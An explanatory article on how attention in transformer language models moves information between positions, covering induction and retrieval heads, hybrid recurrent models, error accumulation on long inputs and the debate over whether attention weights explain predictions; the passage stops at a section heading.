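# Attention, Factual Recall and the Spread of Errors in Transformer Language Models

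## What is attention, and what counts as an error here?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next word. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for machine translation. Attention lets the computation at one word use information from the words before it. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". It computes this prediction at the last word, "of", which doesn't indicate the city, so attention has to bring information over from "Colosseum".

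Attention could also carry mistakes. A prompt may contain a misspelled name, a false sentence, or a wrong answer the model gave earlier, and attention processes those words like any others. Whether the mistake reaches the next answer depends on what information attention takes from the text and what the rest of the network does with it.

### From text to a prediction

The 2017 design had an encoder, which processed the sentence to be translated, and a decoder, which produced the translation. GPT-style language models keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only". Such a model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, sometimes in ways that look arbitrary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that shows non-experts the inside of a model, gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum"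 into four tokens. Every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2) has its own vector, a list of numbers called its embedding.

From then on the model keeps one running vector for each token position. This is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3, and each layer has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). Both compute an update and add it to the stream. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

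$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention update and $m$ the MLP update. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that matters little for the argument.)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read whatever earlier layers wrote. Information, including wrong information, stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing the opposite.

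The MLP layer processes the vector at each position separately, using the same weights. It expands the vector to a larger size, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the usual division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts.

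After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model does this at every position, so it predicts the next token after "The" and "Colosseum" as well as after "of", but only the prediction at the last position extends the text.

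### The formula

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their results to the stream independently. Each head has four matrices of weights. Three of them turn the vectors in the stream into shorter ones, often of 64 or 128 numbers: a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$ at the position $t$ that does the reading, and a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ at every position $i$ open to it. The match between query and key sets how much the head reads from each position, and the value is what it reads there:

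$$w_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} w_{ti}\, v_i$$

Here $w_{ti}$ is the attention weight, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts the mixture back to the full size of the stream. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, because large scores would make the softmax nearly all-or-nothing and hard to train. The condition $i \le t$ is the causal mask, which lets a position read only itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. The full table of weights, with one row for each reading position, is the head's attention pattern.

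For example, suppose a head at the third position of a text scores the three available positions 1.95, 0.69 and 0, after the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.03, 1.99 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10.02, gives weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the values are the single numbers 1, 0 and 0 instead of vectors, the head's output before $W_O$ is the weighted sum 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.7.

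The weights in a row always sum to one, so a head cannot give every position zero weight. It can only put the weight where it has little effect, for instance on a position whose value contributes almost nothing.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices fall into two pairs, each of which matters only through its product. The product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which they call the QK circuit, determines the attention pattern, and so which positions the head reads from. The product of $W_V$ and $W_O$, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from those positions.

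Running a model twice can separate where attention reads from what it moves. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second holds those patterns fixed so that only the OV circuits operate. In the simplified models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, which have attention layers but no MLP layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity is in the choice of where to read.

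The split gives an error at one position two ways to affect a head that reads from another. Go back to the worked case and put a typo at the first position. If the typo leaves the scores alone but changes the value there from 1 to 0, the head still spends 0.7 of its reading on that position and outputs 0. It has faithfully fetched something bad. If the typo instead leaves the value at 1 and drops the score from 1.95 to 0, the weights become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the output falls to 0.25. Here the good information was still in place and the head mostly missed it. Both failures could end in the same wrong word, but only one of them consists of passing on bad content. (There is also a third way in, when the typo sits at the reading position itself and alters the query.)

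What one head writes at a position becomes part of what heads in later layers read there, so heads can combine to move information in several steps. Induction heads depend on such a combination. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them as heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and promote what followed it.

### The only route between positions

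Attention is the only component of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. Each token's embedding depends only on that token, and the normalisation, MLP layers and unembedding each act on one vector at a time.

A model with no layers could only embed the current token and unembed it again. At best, it would learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If the current token were "of", it would make the same prediction whether the sentence was about the Colosseum or the Louvre. Adding MLP layers would not help, since their input would also come only from "of".

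*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this structural fact into a theorem with a computer-checked proof. It borrows taint tracking from software security, where an analyst marks untrusted data and follows the mark through a program. Here the marked data is a span of the prompt, and the mark can reach a later position only through a chain of attention links. The effect of a small change in the span is limited by the attention weights along the chain, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the model's other weights and on the text. If there is no chain, a small change has no effect.

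A head can give a span a high attention weight without the output using it, as the zero values in the worked case suggest. A low weight doesn't rule out influence either, because the factor it is multiplied by may be large, and a full softmax gives every readable position a nonzero weight. Attention weights therefore show which paths an error could take, but not whether it took one.

The rule also does not hold for every architecture. Some recent models replace some of their attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions by carrying a running summary along the text. Most other recent changes to the architecture leave the rule intact. For example, mixture-of-experts models send each token through a selection of MLP blocks, but as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, this routing affects only the MLP update, and all tokens share the same attention layers.

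### Three ways to look inside

Ablation means switching off a component and recording how the output changes. Researchers overwrite the component's activity with zeros, or with its average over many texts. If the model no longer gives the right answer, the component mattered for that prompt, but the ablation does not show what it contributed. When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its internal state encodes that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark and that a location comes next, and an ablation may destroy any of these. An intact answer does not prove that the component was irrelevant, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then make up much of the loss. The result can also change with the replacement value and the measure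 of damage, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out.

Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and copies a component's activity from the second run into the first. The prompts are otherwise the same, so a change in the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" must come from the difference between the landmarks. Patching with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would test the effect of language instead.

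Copying from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply "Rome" alone, restoring one repairs the corrupted run, but the intact run still gives the right answer when one is corrupted.

A positive patching result applies only to the kind of prompt the researcher tested. It can also mislead, because the transplanted activity may put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, or work through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports disagreement about how often patching relies on normally inactive pathways. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several tests that agree: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation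 should destroy it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

The logit lens gives a provisional prediction without changing the model, by applying the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and skipping the remaining layers. It can show "Rome" rising in the ranking from layer to layer. This means that the information is present in a form the unembedding can read, but not that the model uses it. If the lens doesn't reveal the information, that is only weak evidence that it is absent, because layers may encode the same content differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method fails to give plausible predictions for some model families and systematically favours certain tokens where it does work. Their tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer.

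### Five kinds of error

Each run of a model has only two things to draw on, its weights and the text in front of it. A wrong answer must therefore start in the text, in the weights, or in the computation that combines them. With the Colosseum as the example, the possibilities are these:

1. Corrupted words in the input. The prompt reads "The Colloseum is in the city of".
2. False statements in the input. An earlier sentence of the prompt, perhaps from a document that the user pasted in, places the Colosseum in Paris.
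3. The model's own earlier mistakes. The model wrote that sentence about Paris itself, a few lines up.
4. Falsehoods learned in training. The training text repeated the claim about Paris often enough for the model to answer "Paris" to a flawless prompt.
5. Errors on a clean input. The prompt is correct and so was the training text, and the answer is wrong all the same.

Corrupted words can cause problems by changing the tokens the model receives, even when the text states nothing false. Even a missing space can change how a word is split. Elhage and colleagues give the example of " Ralph", which is one token with its leading space but becomes "R" and "alph" without it. A misspelling likewise gives the model different vectors from the start, and some layer must recover the intended word before the model can use any fact about it.

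In a false statement, the tokens are well formed and only the content is wrong. If a prompt says that the Colosseum is in Paris, attention that carries "Paris" to the answer is working as it should. The answer is an error if the user wants the truth, but not if they are writing a novel in which the Colosseum is in Paris. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the prompt gives one answer and the model's parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and holds in its weights, gives another.

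Attention layers process a model's own mistake much as they process a false statement written by someone else. Chat software adds tokens that mark whose turn it is, but the words themselves enter with the same embeddings whoever wrote them. The difference is that the model's output becomes input for the next step, so a mistake may lead to another, which is then added to the text as well. The newest token is at the position where the next prediction forms, so it can influence that prediction through the residual stream alone, even if no head attends to it from another position.

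A model can repeat a falsehood it learned in training even when the prompt contains no error. Attention still plays a part, because in the process that Geva and colleagues describe, MLP layers add information to the vector at the subject, information about the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads then extract the answer. Those heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so attention may store some of the falsehood as well as extract it.

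Errors can also arise on a clean input, and leaving them out would overstate how much attention passes on existing mistakes. Elhage and colleagues found an example in models with a single attention layer, where the head itself produces the error. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit promotes both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", so the head cannot link "in" to "mind" alone.

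The kinds of error overlap in places. Typing "Austria" for "Australia" is a typo, but the resulting sentence is well formed and may be false. If a model never saw a fact in training and guesses wrongly, it has made an error on a clean input rather than repeated a learned falsehood, but the user sees the same confident wrong word in both cases. An arithmetic slip in the second line of a calculation is an error on a clean input when the model writes it, but by the third line it is one of the model's own earlier mistakes.

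The claim that attention propagated an error is causal. It means that there was a mistake at an earlier position, a chain of attention links led from it to the answer, and the answer would have been right without it. The last condition is the one to test, by correcting the mistake, leaving everything else unchanged and running the model again. If the answer is still wrong, the error came from somewhere else.

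## How does attention connect words that are far apart?

Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a single fixed-size vector, its state, at every word. If an answer depends on a name 1,000 words back, the state has to retain information about that name through 1,000 updates, each of which also adds information about a new word. In an attention layer, the last position compares its query directly with the key at the name's position, so information about the name can reach it in one step, even if the name is 10,000 words back.

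*Attention Is All You Need* compared architectures by their maximum path length, the largest number of steps a signal needs to get from one position to another. Path length affects training as well as use, because training adjusts the weights by sending a correction signal backward along the same path. A long path makes it harder to learn that two distant words are related. Recurrent networks still have this problem, and *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) presents a training method that gives them the constant path length of a transformer.

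Direct access costs computation. For a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of size $d$, the comparison looks like this, leaving out constant factors:

| Layer | Computation | Steps that must run one after another | Maximum path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | $n^2 d$ | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Attention within a window of $r$ tokens | $r n d$ | 1 | $n/r$ |

The $n^2$ comes from scoring every position against every earlier one. Dividing the first row by the second shows that attention needs $n/d$ times the computation of a recurrent layer. The 2017 model translated single sentences and had $d = 512$, so for a 50-token sentence, attention needed about a tenth of the computation of a recurrent layer. At 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, it would need about 195 times the computation of a recurrent layer.

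Generating text also takes more resources as the text gets longer, because the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache and reads them again for every new token. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the difference between later and earlier tokens at up to seven times for leading open-weight models.

Many tokens can be generated without attention to distant text, but some depend on it. In *On-Demand Attention*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) restricted attention during generation to the first four positions and the most recent 2,048. On a set of synthetic long-context tasks with inputs of 64,000 tokens, the score of the model Qwen3-8B fell from 83.1 to 14.2. They then trained a small add-on that determines at each step whether to redo the computation with full attention. It did so at about 58% of steps, and the score recovered to 82.1.

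### The induction circuit

A short path only makes a distant word available. A head still has to find the right one, and the induction circuit is the best-understood example of how that works. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A model with this circuit raises the probability of "sat" as the next token, using two heads in different layers:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before and copies information about it into the residual stream. The position of "sat" now carries a mark that means "preceded by 'cat'", and the position of "on" carries one that means "preceded by 'sat'".
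2. At the final "cat", the induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from the marks, not from the tokens themselves. The query for "cat" therefore matches the position of "sat". It doesn't match the first "cat", whose mark is "The".
3. The head's OV circuit copies the token at the matching position, "sat", and raises its logit.

If the software picks "sat", that becomes the newest token, the match moves to "on", and the model can repeat the whole sentence this way.

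The first head has to identify the previous token, but the attention formula contains no information about order. The 2017 design therefore adds to each token's embedding a vector that encodes the token's position, built from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. The vector for a position shifted by a fixed amount is then a linear function of the original vector, so a head can learn a rule such as "one position back". The induction head itself matches on content, so the earlier "cat" can be seven or seven thousand tokens away.

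One layer isn't enough for this, because the key at "sat" could reflect only "sat" and its position, leaving nothing for "cat" to match. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but not in models with one. They identified these heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. Statistics learned in training can't help predict the second half of such a sequence, so a head that attends to the right token there and raises its logit must be using the context.

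"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports a study of 34 transformers over the course of training, with more than 50,000 head ablations. Induction heads form during a short phase early in training, when the models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time shifted this improvement to the same time. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the improvement. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and it partly rests on looser forms of induction that match similar rather than identical tokens.

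The circuit works the same way whether or not the earlier text was right. If the first sentence had read "The cat sta on the mat", the same three steps would promote "sta".

### Retrieval heads

Induction continues a pattern already in the text. Answering questions about a long document is harder because the words of the question rarely come right before the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for the heads that find and copy such answers. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher hides an unrelated sentence (the needle) in a long document and asks the model about it. In one test, the needle was a sentence that called eating a sandwich in Dolores Park the best activity in San Francisco.

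While the model writes its answer, the researchers record where each head puts its highest attention weight. If that position lies in the needle and holds the very token that the model is writing, the head has copied that token. The retrieval score of a head $h$ is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Each model went through about 600 tests, with three needles, 20 document lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten insertion points for each length.

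In four model families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the study's threshold for a retrieval head, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. When developers trained a model further, for chat or for longer inputs, it used largely the same retrieval heads as before, so the ability to retrieve seems to come from the first round of training.

The score only shows that a head's attention and the model's output coincide. The causal evidence comes from ablation. With the top 50 retrieval heads switched off, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Switching off the same number of random heads did far less damage. The models still wrote fluently after ablation; one, when asked about San Francisco, recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. Ablation also hurt step-by-step written reasoning, where the model has to refer back to the question, but had little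 effect on answers given without written reasoning, which draw mainly on parametric memory.

The needle test also shows how retrieval fails in an intact model. Sometimes the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the document, and the model returned an irrelevant passage. When the model made something up, the heads had mostly put their attention weight on the first token of the input, where it has little effect. Both errors occurred on clean input, with the right answer in the document.

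The score counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can therefore miss heads that support paraphrase or inference.

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) tested the importance of retrieval heads by training models to prefer their normal answers to the answers they gave with those heads ablated. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 46.4 to 48.7 on a mixed benchmark at 128,000 tokens. Ablating other heads instead gave 47.2, so about a third of the gain did not depend on ablating retrieval heads in particular. With Qwen3-8B, ablating random heads worked slightly better at that length than ablating retrieval heads. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between the models to how retrieval is distributed across heads, since the gains were larger where a few heads do most of the retrieving.

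### Models that mix attention with recurrence

In a pure transformer, only attention moves information between positions. Hybrid models allow a comparison because they replace most attention layers with recurrent layers, which also move information between positions. Recurrent layers need less computation on long texts. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, had two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, process a context, then deleted either the attention cache or the recurrent state before asking about it. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up an entry in a small dictionary or list with only the attention cache, but got nothing right with only the recurrent state. When told to answer in a certain language, they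 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy at following the instruction with only the recurrent state, and almost none with only the attention cache. With only the attention cache, they could still name the language they were supposed to use, but they answered in English.

Deleting half of a model's memory puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and this could account for some of the losses. The researchers therefore also paired the attention cache from one context with the intact recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the value from the first context, in the language requested in the second.

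The two kinds of memory also fail differently. After a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep", models with only the recurrent state often answered that "sleep" had been on it. With only the attention cache, they correctly answered that it had not.

The split between attention and recurrence is less clean on realistic questions. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh et al., 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on six question-answering datasets with an average context of 84,000 tokens. The full model answered 30.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 20.2% when information from the context could reach the question only through attention, and to 5.1% when it could do so only through recurrence. Attention alone preserved 63% of the full model's accuracy on questions whose answer appears word for word in the text, but 46% on the others, so the recurrent state contributes more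 when the model has to infer the answer.

Attention also depends on the recurrent layers for its queries. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary with eight entries such as "mango=wood" and asked for one of them. They then ran a second prompt with the same dictionary but a question about a different key, and copied the output of a single block of recurrent layers at the last position from the second prompt into the first. In 97% to 99% of cases, the model answered the second prompt's question, although the text of the first prompt was unchanged. A wrong query can therefore produce a wrong answer even when the text is correct.

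By contrast, removing that same block left the model's accuracy at 100%. The next attention layer's weight on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers made up for it. Smaller hybrids could not compensate this way, and accuracy fell to 13% in one and to zero in another.

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) reports one exception to attention's role in recall. It used questions that need two lookups, such as where the ball is when the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. In all twelve models tested, hybrid and pure, attention layers were mainly responsible for the second lookup, from "Alice" to "garden". But in four of seven hybrids, recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also retrieve the answer. Writing a different fact into the memory of those layers multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7. This is compatible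 with the zero that Afendulev and colleagues measured, since a memory can shift the odds without being strong enough to produce the right answer by itself.

### How small errors add up over a long input

The softmax never gives a readable position a weight of exactly zero, so a large number of irrelevant positions can together take most of the weight. Suppose a head gives the one relevant token a score of 10 and all others a score of 0. The exponential of 10 is about 22,026, so the relevant token gets 99.5% of the weight among 100 irrelevant tokens, but only 18% among 100,000. A trained head can separate the scores more sharply than this.

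In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) built a theory of mistakes on this kind of leakage. The theory covers repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as adding long numbers, where each step requires only a few tokens from the context. They compare the real model with an imaginary one that solves the task perfectly. The real model's query and key matrices differ slightly from the perfect model's, so it gives every token in the context a slightly wrong weight. These errors add up to an error vector at the output, and the model writes a wrong token once the vector's length exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

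How fast the error grows with the task length $c$ depends on whether the small errors cancel. Independent errors partly cancel, and the variance of their total grows in proportion to $c$. But a long number repeats the same ten digits, and if the model gives too much weight to one 7, it probably does so for every 7. The errors then point in the same direction, and the variance grows as $c^2$. Raju and Netrapalli write the variance as $\sigma^2 c^{2\alpha}$, with $\alpha = \tfrac12$ for independent errors and $\alpha = 1$ for fully correlated ones, and they use $\alpha = 1$.

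They further assume that the largest error made during an answer has $q$ components, each with a normal distribution around zero. Here $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The accuracy $a$ is the probability that the squares of these components add up to less than $\tau^2$:

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)} \int_0^{\,q/(2rc^{2\alpha})} t^{\,q/2-1} e^{-t}\, dt, \qquad r = \frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

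The gamma function $\Gamma$ only scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. That leaves two numbers to fit for each model and task, $q$ and the noise rate $r$.

With $q = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$ the integral is easy to solve, and the formula becomes

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

For $r = 0.0001$ and a length of 50, $rc^2$ is 0.25, so the accuracy is $1 - e^{-4}$, or about 0.98. The table compares this curve with a simpler one in which every token has the same independent chance of being wrong. The simpler curve is adjusted to match this one at length 100.

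| Length $c$ | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Same chance of error at every token |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The formula predicts near-perfect accuracy up to a certain length and then a steep fall. A user may think the model has suddenly lost the ability to do the task, although the noise per token does not change with length.

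For very long tasks, the upper limit of the integral is close to zero, so $e^{-t}$ is about 1 and the integral is approximately $\tfrac{2}{q}$ times the upper limit raised to the power $q/2$. The upper limit shrinks as $c^{-2\alpha}$, so the accuracy shrinks as $c^{-\alpha q}$. With $q = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the accuracy shrinks as $c^{-2}$, and doubling the length eventually cuts it to a quarter. In the paper's main text, the exponent is $-2\alpha q$, which would cut it to a sixteenth, but the expansion in the appendix agrees with $-\alpha q$.

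Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using 203,019 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear transformations, choosing the non-adjacent list elements with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, multiplication, binary addition, and decimal addition with and without a prescribed method. The curves fitted well in almost all cases. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed even though the prompt spelled out the algorithm, so an inability to work out a method can't be the whole explanation. Other researchers had interpreted a similar collapse on this puzzle as a failure of reasoning.

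The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model switches methods depending on the length, which would violate their assumption that it uses a single procedure. The formula did fit when the prompt prescribed one method, which supports their explanation, though they proposed it only after the formula had failed.

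The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the curve. The study measured how often answers were right but did not examine attention weights, so any other process that produces noise of this shape would fit equally well. The data also don't show whether the errors are correlated, since $\alpha = \tfrac12$ fits as well on average as $\alpha = 1$. Raju and Netrapalli prefer $\alpha = 1$ because it gives small values of $q$ that are easier to interpret. But even excluding the case where the formula failed, the fitted values of $q$ range from 0.56, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition with the prescribed method, to about 14, and 0.56 is hard to interpret as a number of competing tokens.

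In another experiment that bears on attention, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. The labels should make it easier for a head to pick out the right digit among many similar ones. The fitted noise rate fell to about a sixth of its previous value, and Flash outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also broke the problem into smaller steps, which may have helped too.

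### Long inputs in 2026

The best-known finding for ordinary documents dates from 2023, when researchers reported that models use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle. They called this pattern "lost in the middle". Newer models still show it. *General Decision Models* (2026) found it in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a restricted set of outputs, with inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

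Scores fall further on much longer inputs, by amounts that differ widely between models. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the top of the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average, by 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7. Some of the drop occurred because the test software cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model, so the attention heads never received that text.

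The losses also depend on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score in the same study fell from 85.0 to 49.7, while its score for learning a task from examples in the prompt stayed at 98.3. By contrast, *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that recall had become nearly perfect at 512,000 tokens in the leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Its models were newer, but its tests were also different. In ATLAS's retrieval task, the model has to return a particular one of eight similar needles, so a head that matches on content has less information for picking out the right one than it would if that needle stood out.

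In LEAPS, the leading models did badly at state tracking, which means working out the result of a long series of changes. In one task, balls lie under cups, the prompt lists thousands of swaps, and the model has to say, without running code, where the balls end up. On this and two similar tasks, the leading models often did no better than simple guessing strategies. Across all the models, scores on state tracking and on learning patterns from many observations fell by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

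Like the tasks of Raju and Netrapalli, cup swapping consists of easy steps, and a single mistake spoils the result. Accumulating attention errors may well contribute to failures, but they can't be the only cause, because Yen and colleagues found that some models wrote out swap after swap until they reached the token limit, without ever giving an answer.

Length alone doesn't make a task hard. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on many of the basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their performance dropped sharply when the tasks were harder in other ways.

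Long inputs take more compute and often lower accuracy, so one remedy is to keep them short. *You don't need long context* reports little or no loss of accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when models frequently compact their context, replacing the earlier text with a shorter version. Later answers can then use only what the shorter version kept from that text, and if the model wrote this version itself, any mistake in it is one of the model's own earlier mistakes.

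## What does an attention pattern show about what a model is doing?

Software can shade each word of a prompt by the weight that an attention head gives it, but the darkest words are not reliably the reasons for the model's answer. Checking the shading of a false sentence is therefore not enough to find out whether it caused a wrong answer. The retrieval score from the previous section relies partly on reading attention this way, since it depends on where a head puts its highest weight.

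### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading, mostly on recurrent networks with a single attention layer. The recurrent part processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

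They compared each word's attention weight with how much the prediction changes when that word is left out, and with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement with the gradient was between −0.02 and 0.49, depending on the dataset. It rose to between 0.50 and 0.79 when they replaced the recurrent part of the model with one that processes each word separately.

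They then held the word vectors fixed and searched for weights that were as different as possible from the model's own but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the model's weights emphasised "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. Such weights existed for many texts in all the datasets. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights did change positive predictions, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease.

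Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, but the search replaced them with numbers chosen separately for each text. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so it's unsurprising that another set of weights gives the same result. They also argued that the weights can be an explanation without being the only one.

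They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. When every word had equal weight, F1 scores on two topic-classification datasets hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so those datasets can't settle the question. They then retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied a lot on some of the data, which makes the alternatives from the search less surprising.

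A fairer version of the search was to train a whole second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention weights. This worked, though the weights couldn't differ as much as in the original search. Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave various weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours, and measured its F1 score:

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
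|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful even to a different model, so they contain information about which words matter. The imitating model's weights were worse than equal weights on both film-review datasets. They did well on the anaemia dataset, but there they were also closer to the original weights.

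The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what the model computed. Tracing an error requires a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention weights as a source of plausible explanations. But they also confirmed that other weights can produce the same predictions, and they caution against treating the weights as the one faithful account.

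The result for separately processed words suggests a reason for the mismatch. In a recurrent network, the vector at "was" can already contain information about "waste", so a weight on a position isn't the same as a weight on the word there. Neither paper tested transformers, but the same reason would apply to them because every attention layer mixes information between positions.

### Large weights with little effect

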